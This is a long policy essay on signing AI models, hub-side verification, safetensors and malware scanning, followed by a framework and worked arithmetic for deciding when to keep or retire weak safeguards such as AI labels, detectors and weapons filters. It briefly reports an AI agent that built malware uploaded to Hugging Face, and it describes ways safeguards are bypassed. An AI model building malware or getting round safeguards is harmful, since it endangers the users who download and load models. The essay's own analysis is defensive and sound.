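A signed manifest could narrow the search for a tampered model in the same way. Suppose a bank's copy of a model behaves strangely. If a file doesn't match the manifest, somebody changed it after the developer signed. If everything matches, the fault was there when the developer signed, and the bank should ask about training and release. An ordinary hash recorded at download can't separate these cases because, as Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing is for the bad days*, it shows only that the file hasn't changed since then, and the file may have been wrong from the start.

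For signatures to be useful after an incident, models have to be signed beforehand, when signing seems pointless. Few people need to check the signatures routinely, but somebody has to keep them.

### Checking by the user or by the hub

Most users will never run a verification command, so OpenSSF and Google tried moving the work to the hub, the site that hosts the models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype in which developers upload models as usual, and the hub signs each model in the uploader's name through Sigstore, verifies the signature and displays the result.

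This makes signing nearly effortless, which matters for adoption. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of the commits it examined, but on fewer than 10% of those that people pushed themselves. GitHub's own systems presumably signed most of the others.

Users get weaker protection when the hub signs models and displays their verification status. An attacker who takes over a developer's hub account can upload a malicious model, and the hub will sign it in the developer's name. An attacker who controls the hub can display any status. Checking a signature that the developer made outside the hub protects users against both attacks, provided the developer's signing account is separate and still secure.

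A hub's "signed" badge could also mislead people, as the browser padlock did, because anyone with an account could get one. Naming the signer would be more accurate, but the browser experiments suggest that few people would read the name.

If the software that loads the model checks signatures automatically, users don't have to notice anything. The loader could record who signed the last version and stop loading if the signer changed. It would still be useful for the hub to reject invalid signatures at upload, as PyPI does with attestations.

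### What signing costs

Sigstore removes the need to guard a key for years, but signers and verifiers then depend on Sigstore and on a login provider. Companies can run their own version instead, as IBM does with its login service. NVIDIA uses a conventional certificate, and its instructions tell users to download that certificate from the same catalog service as the model. An attacker who controlled the service could replace both, so a careful user would save a copy of the certificate in advance.

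Hashing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that such delays make checking at every stage of production impractical on ordinary processors, and that each change to the model requires a new signature. An organization can avoid most of the delay by verifying a model once and then storing it where nobody can modify it.

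The tools are also new. The first full release, in April 2025, used one of several test formats, which caused compatibility problems for early adopters who had chosen another. Sigstore labeled version 1.1.1 "alpha", and IBM warns that its signing feature is experimental and may change in ways that break users' systems. The working group plans another format that would combine signatures and other signed claims, such as test results, in one file.

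If loaders refused every model that failed the check, they would also block models because of honest mistakes. IBM tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file in their copy, so a stray note in the folder could cause a failure. Maven Central required signatures, but more than a quarter of them were invalid in 2023. Almost all the failures came from problems with keys, such as expired or missing ones, so a strict check would have blocked a lot of legitimate software.

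### Safer file formats and malware scans

Developers have two other common defenses against malicious models. One is Hugging Face's safetensors format, which stores only the weights and a description of them. This prevents a problem with older model files, which could contain instructions that ran as soon as someone loaded them. The other is scanners, which check uploaded files for known signs of malware.

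| Attack | Signature, if somebody checks it | Safer format | Malware scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file after signing | Detects it | Blocks code in the weights only | Detects it if the new file resembles known malware |
| An impostor copies a famous model's name | Detects it if the user knows the real signer | No help | Same as above |
| The publisher hides code in the weights file | No help | Blocks it | Often detects it |
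| The publisher hides code in another file | No help | No help | Sometimes detects it |
| The publisher trains the model to misbehave | No help | No help | No help |

For someone downloading an unknown developer's model, a safer format is the most useful of the three, because it works without the user knowing or checking anything. But it protects only the weights file. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a popular Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any computer that loaded it.

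Scanners produce both false positives and false negatives. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) ran a common set of malware rules over Hugging Face repositories and got matches in 6.98% of them, mostly for harmless features such as particular file types. In November 2026, an attacker uploaded a malicious repository that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled the repository the same day.

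A signature wouldn't have stopped that attacker, who could have signed the files from the same account. But the three defenses fail for different reasons, so signing adds protection the others can't, mainly against tampering with a trusted developer's model.

### Closer to the replacements than to the retired schemes

Hugging Face's commit signatures look much like the PGP signatures that PyPI dropped. Few developers made them, most were invalid, and outsiders couldn't get the keys. If the 2023 figures still hold, Hugging Face should replace its commit signatures with signatures on whole models.

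The OpenSSF method has more in common with PyPI's attestations, because a hub can sign automatically and users of Sigstore signatures don't have to search for keys. But it shares Docker Content Trust's main weakness, which is that users have to go out of their way to check signatures. Good tools also aren't enough to get people to sign, since every signature on Docker Hub was valid but only 1% of uploads had one.

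Schorlemmer and colleagues found that registries' policies had the largest effect on how many developers signed. Signing on PyPI fell after the site stopped encouraging it in 2018, while news of major attacks had no clear effect on any registry they studied. Model signing therefore needs a registry to push for it, and Hugging Face is the obvious candidate. It could start with its most popular models, since The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That would still be about 15,000 repositories, based on the 996,939 the site had in August 2024 according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025).

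### Verdict

Model signing is worth keeping, and the most important fix is to make model loaders check signatures automatically. Signing is already worthwhile for an organization that signs the models it trains and verifies them before use, because the organization doesn't need anyone else to take part. Maruseac mentioned cases where interns sabotaged each other's training runs by corrupting a saved copy of the model. If the training software had signed each saved copy and verified it before restarting, it could have caught changes made after signing.

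For public downloads, model signing has so far mostly given investigators a better record. That justifies automatic signing that takes few resources, but not much manual work by developers. Hubs shouldn't present a signature as a sign of safety.

The case for public signing would be much weaker if the major hubs and loaders still didn't check signatures in several years, or if the volunteers and companies behind the tool stopped maintaining it, as happened with Docker's signing code. Evidence that people take a "signed" badge to mean "safe" would be a reason to remove the badge but keep the signatures. Hubs could reasonably require signatures once signing at upload is automatic and honest failures are rare, and they should ask publishers of compressed copies to record how they made them.

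## How should someone decide, and how is a safeguard retired without harm?

Anyone responsible for a weak safeguard can settle most of the argument over it by running seven checks and then choosing among the five options. Schneier (2002) proposed a similar approach in *Crypto-Gram*, judging any security measure by what problem it solves, how well it solves it, what new problems it adds, what it costs, and whether it is worth the cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that AI developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence is good enough. A weak, partly adopted safeguard also needs checks on its coverage, what it adds to the other layers, and what people think a missing mark means.

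| Check | Points to keeping | Points to retiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the adversary | A test could prove the claim wrong | Nobody can name a harm it should reduce |
| 2. Measure coverage | It reaches many risky cases, or helps an adopter who acts alone | It misses nearly all risky cases and helps no one alone |
| 3. Test it against an informed attacker | Each attack takes fresh skill or money | A free public method defeats it, and people use that method |
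| 4. Switch it off for a sample | Harm rises | Nothing changes where the claim predicts a change |
| 5. Ask users what it means | They read a blank as "unknown" | They read a blank as approval, whatever the wording |
| 6. Count upkeep and wrongful flags | Mistakes are rare and easy to undo | Mistakes hurt people who never chose it and can't easily recover |
| 7. Look for a repair or a gatekeeper | A tested repair exists, or someone can require adoption | Each repair opens a new hole, or nobody maintains it |

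### How to run the checks

A useful claim about a safeguard is specific enough to be proved false. "A newsroom can identify an unedited picture from this model" could turn out to be false, whereas "the watermark fights misinformation" is too vague for any result to disprove. The AI Security Institute suggests starting from the developer's own rules, so that a ban on using a model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. It also recommends naming the attackers the developer has in mind.

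Coverage depends heavily on which cases someone counts. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers uploaded images and videos from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. The researchers also examined 500 real posts, which they found mostly by searching for subjects such as war and floods. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified had a platform label, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. A platform should judge its labeling on real deepfakes, because test files come straight from the generator, while real ones may have lost their marks or never had any.

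The attacker in the third check should know how the safeguard works. Schneier gives the example of a no-fly zone around a nuclear reactor, which helps only if a hijacker respects it or if the zone is large enough to leave time to react. Testers should record the hours, money and skill that each successful attack took, and whether a stranger could repeat it for free.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could use evaluation results to model how much the extra effort needed to bypass safeguards deters real attackers. It suggests testing the parts of a system separately and combining the results, since testing everything at once is often impractical. The combined estimate has to account for overlap between the parts.

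To measure marginal protection, the owner switches the safeguard off for a random sample and leaves everything else running. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes a similar experiment. For three months around the 2020 US election, researchers removed posts by repeat sources of untrustworthy content from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed, including belief in false claims. A filter can therefore reduce exposure without changing the outcome its owner cares about, at least within three months. The owner should name that outcome before the test starts, so that a drop in exposure isn't mistaken for success.

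Testing whether a safeguard prevents a rare harm requires a very large sample. Suppose one user in 10,000 reports a scam each month, and a platform wants to know whether its safeguard prevents a fifth of them. By the usual statistical standards, a one-month test needs about 3.5 million users in each group. A school or small company can't run such a test, so it would have to measure something more common.

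Nobody should test a weapons filter by switching it off for real users. The developer can instead replay recorded attacks on a private copy of the system with and without the filter, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their stack.

Asking people whether they like a safeguard is a poor way to learn what they believe about it. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of those who had seen AI labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% didn't, although people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. A better test is to show some people the product with the safeguard's visible sign and others the product without it, then ask both groups about items the safeguard missed. If people trust those items too much, the owner should first try changing or hiding the sign.

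Upkeep includes the time that staff and wrongly flagged people spend on appeals. If a platform mislabels 950 genuine images a month, a fifth of the images' owners appeal, and each appeal takes ten minutes to review, staff spend about 32 hours a month on reviews. The safeguard's owner should also break the errors down by group and profession.

Joining two weak safeguards can sometimes repair them. Young and colleagues find that a watermark alone can't show with high confidence that a file is an exact copy of the one its maker marked. But a watermark that leads to a stored content credential can show this if the credential's hash matches the file.

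A gatekeeper can get a safeguard widely adopted without making it work. Schneier wrote in 2002 that firewalls had become universal because auditors demanded them, though companies installed most of them too badly to be effective. Gatekeepers should therefore set rules about results, such as how many of a company's own images its detector recognizes.

The combination of results suggests which option to choose:

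- Keep the safeguard if it reduces harm and people understand it.
- Repair it if coverage is the main fault and someone can raise it.
- Demote it if it catches real cases but people read too much into it.
- Replace it if something else does the same job for the same people.
- Retire it if it adds little or does serious harm, and nobody has a workable repair.

Harm to bystanders can justify retirement even when a protection has some value, as it did with browser key pinning.

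### When labels help more than they hurt

For AI labels, a platform can combine the results on coverage and belief in one calculation. Suppose that a share *c* of the fakes on the platform carry a label. Each labeled fake brings a benefit *b*, because viewers believe it less. Each unlabeled fake does extra harm *h*, because some viewers take the missing label as a good sign. Leaving costs aside, the average net gain per fake is:

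cb − (1 − c)h

Labels help when *cb* is greater than (1 − *c*)*h*. Moving every term with *c* to one side gives *c*(*b* + *h*) > *h*, so the condition is:

c > h / (b + h)

If *h* is zero, any coverage helps. If *h* equals *b*, the platform has to label more than half of the fakes for the labels to help.

A platform that receives a million uploads a month, 5% of them synthetic, and labels 40% of the synthetic ones will label 20,000 and miss 30,000. If the harm from each missed upload (*h*) is a quarter of the benefit from each labeled one (*b*), break-even coverage is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, close to the 17% implied by Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment. The labels bring 20,000*b* of benefit and the missing labels do 7,500*b* of harm, for a net gain of 12,500*b* a month before costs.

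At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the platform also wrongly labels 950 of the 950,000 genuine uploads. If each mistake does harm *w*, the net gain falls to 12,500*b* − 950*w*. Labelling still does more good than harm unless a wrongful label does more than about 13 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrongful label may do that much harm when it leads people to dismiss a news photographer's evidence, but it is very unlikely to when the image is a holiday snapshot.

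Several changes would reverse the result. The table assumes that a wrongful label does five times as much harm as a correct one does good.

| Change to the example | Net gain per month, before costs |
|---|---|
| None | 7,750*b* |
| Coverage falls from 40% to 15% | −7,875*b* |
| *h* rises from a quarter to three-quarters of *b* | −7,250*b* |
| The false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% | −1,750*b* |
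| Only 0.5% of uploads are synthetic | −3,725*b* |

If each unlabeled fake got three times as many views as a labeled one, the effect would be the same as tripling *h*, so a platform should weight its figures by views.

An average over all fakes can also make labels look useful even when they fail on the dangerous ones. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 synthetic images are meant to deceive, and the platform labels only 5% of those because their makers avoid marks. The labels gain 100*b* on these images but lose 475*b*, so they slightly help deceivers, even though overall coverage is twice the break-even level. If labeling a harmless picture brings little benefit, this smaller calculation is the one to rely on. The 33% coverage of deepfakes in *Drowning in AI Slop* is well above a 20% break-even level, but it would only match the break-even level if *h* were half of *b*.

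The formula leaves out the effect on unlabeled genuine photographs, which viewers may believe slightly more. This is a gain when the caption is accurate and a loss when it is false. The values of *b* and *h* also come from surveys, so a platform close to break-even should run its own experiment.

A platform whose label coverage is below break-even can hide the labels and keep detecting, so that moderators still have the information. In the EU, it has a strong reason to raise coverage instead. The Digital Services Act doesn't strictly require labels, but it lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take against systemic risks, and official guidance recommends it.

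### Keeping a standard alive until adoption rises

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open. Maintaining a little-used standard has option value if the standard would become valuable with wider adoption. DMARC, an email protection, had option value in 2017, when few domains used it.

Suppose a standard costs 1 unit a year to maintain and has a 30% chance of catching on within five years, in which case it would be worth 20 units. The expected gain of 6 units exceeds the five-year cost of 5, so the standard is worth keeping. If the chance were 20%, the expected gain would be only 4 units, and the standard wouldn't be worth keeping.

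This calculation assumes that dropping the standard would lose it for good. If the owner could relaunch it later for 2 units, keeping it would save only 30% of 2 units, or 0.6, which doesn't justify spending 5. Option value is therefore highest for something that many organizations would have to agree on again, such as the format for content credentials, and low for a badge on one company's website, which the company can restore at any time.

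People can also use option value as an excuse never to retire anything, because adoption might always rise next year. In the discussion of Palmer's proposal to remove key pinning, jbash asked Chrome to give the feature "5 years or more" without naming anything that would persuade more sites to use it.

Anyone who keeps a safeguard for its option value should name the event they expect to raise adoption and the date they expect it by. This is possible for content credentials, because California's law will require large platforms to look for provenance data from January 2027. The case for text watermarks outside the EU is weaker because, as *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out, the party that pays to add a watermark may not be the one that benefits from checking it. That mismatch won't go away with time alone, so the case for waiting depends on a government or large customer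 stepping in.

### Review dates and thresholds

Setting a review date and a threshold in advance makes it harder to keep a safeguard out of habit or drop it after one bad headline. Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017) gives usage thresholds for removing browser features. Usage on 0.1% of page visits counts as large, while anything below about 0.00001% is generally trivial. Chrome users view around 771 billion pages a month, so seriously breaking even 0.0001% of them would frustrate someone every three seconds.

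These thresholds have been controversial. In *rethinking our removal policy*, Vafai (2014) thought the figures then in circulation, 0.03% and 0.06%, were at least ten times too high, and doubted that a fixed number made sense because each removal requires weighing usage against cost.

Mirian, Bhagat and colleagues (2019), in *Web Feature Deprecation*, found no reliable natural cut-off in Chrome's usage data, so they based their thresholds on past decisions about 117 features that Chrome's developers had successfully marked for removal. On Windows, the limit was 0.002% of page loads for a feature dropped because a standard had changed, 0.04% for one with a security problem, and 0.13% for one removed to make developers' work less confusing. They acknowledged that those decisions were partly intuitive, so their numbers may reproduce old mistakes. Setting different limits for different reasons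 still makes sense. An owner can retire a harmful safeguard while more people use it than would be acceptable for one that is merely untidy.

Low usage should prompt a review of a safeguard, but it shouldn't settle whether to retire it. Removing one file-related feature that accounted for 0.0000008% of usage severely broke some customers' systems and required emergency fixes. The Chromium project warns that its usage counts often miss companies, many of which don't send usage statistics. The few people who use an AI detector might similarly include the investigators who most need it.

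The AI Security Institute wants AI developers to set thresholds for measured effectiveness in advance and to watch for rising risk after release, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the model. Developers can use this process to tell when a safeguard is too weak, but it has no rule for deciding when one is no longer needed. The following examples add such a rule.

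| Safeguard | When to review it | Result that should prompt a change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels on a platform | Every six months | Coverage of realistic deepfakes is below break-even twice in a row | Raise coverage or hide the labels |
| AI-text detector at a university | After each product update | More than 3 flags in 3,000 essays from before ChatGPT | Stop using it in student cases |
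| Weapons filter | After each published bypass or strong open-model release | Free models give the same help | Narrow the filter |
| Signatures on public models | Every two years | No major hub or loader checks them | Stop asking developers for manual work |

The numbers are starting points that each owner should adjust before seeing any results. The owner also has to decide what happens if nobody does the review. Without a review, a weapons filter should stay on, because removing it by mistake could be catastrophic. A university should stop using an unreviewed detector in misconduct cases, because the people it harms can't make the university check it.

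Developers may keep a safeguard even after the condition for retiring it is met. In 2017, Palmer planned to remove Chrome's built-in list of pinned keys once the browser required Certificate Transparency for every public certificate. Chrome later met that condition, but its developers kept the list. They may have had good reasons, but a review should have a named decision-maker, who should publish the reasons for any exception.

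### How to retire a safeguard

A replacement should be available before a safeguard is retired, and it should work for the people who will lose the old protection. Mirian and colleagues cite a study of eight Java libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Programmers replaced 62% of the uses of outdated functions when the libraries' developers offered an alternative, compared with 49% when they didn't. Chromium removed a pop-up window feature called showModalDialog that fewer than 0.006% of page views used. There was no good substitute, and the removal caused a lot of trouble, particularly inside companies.

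Advance notice gives the owner time to find users it didn't know about. Palmer wrote that no website would stop working without pinning. Within hours, a reply explained that Cyph, the encrypted messaging service, used deliberately failed pins in its security design. Chrome's engineers considered this a misuse of the feature, but learned of it months before the planned removal. Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* describes the current process, in which warnings appear in tools developers already use, alongside a published timeline. An owner who announces a retirement should carry it out or formally cancel it. A participant in Chromium's *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal* discussion warned that printing removal messages for a popular feature, then leaving it in place, teaches developers to ignore them.

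Public notice can also help attackers, who learn when a protection will end. A developer that replaces a weapons filter should run the new one alongside the old until tests show that it works, and announce the change afterward.

Removal should happen in stages. Chrome first switches a feature off by default but lets sites that need more time apply to turn it back on temporarily. It deletes the code only when sites no longer rely on it. Docker interrupted signing before it interrupted signature checks, and the same order suits AI watermarks. A company that drops a watermark should stop adding it but keep the detector running for years, because marked images will still be in circulation. It should also publish the date on which marking stopped, so that nobody draws conclusions from a missing mark on a later image. In the EU, it would need to have another marking method in place before it stopped.

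Removing a safeguard is harder to monitor than removing an ordinary feature, such as a browser feature whose loss breaks pages and prompts complaints. After a safeguard is removed, everything seems to work, and the only change may be a slow rise in fraud. The owner should measure the harm named in the original claim before the removal and keep measuring it afterward, ideally with the safeguard still running for a small random group.

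The owner of a safeguard needs a way to restore it before starting to remove it. The Chromium browser once added a feature that clashed with a popular business application, and its developers had to rush out a new version because they had no remote switch to turn the feature off. Since late 2022 they have tried to put any risky change behind such a switch. When they get one or two complaints during testing, they also expect roughly a hundred times as much trouble after full release. The owner of an AI safeguard should keep its code, keys and test results for a fixed period and decide in advance how large a rise in harm would justify restoring it. If a classifier has been off for a year, the owner should test it against current attacks before relying on it again.

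Finally, the owner should state plainly what removing the safeguard leaves unprotected. Docker's guide lists the settings that show whether a reader is affected, tells everyone else to stop reading, and explains what affected readers lose by switching the old check off. A platform that stops labeling AI images could say that it no longer identifies them and that an unlabeled image may or may not be real.
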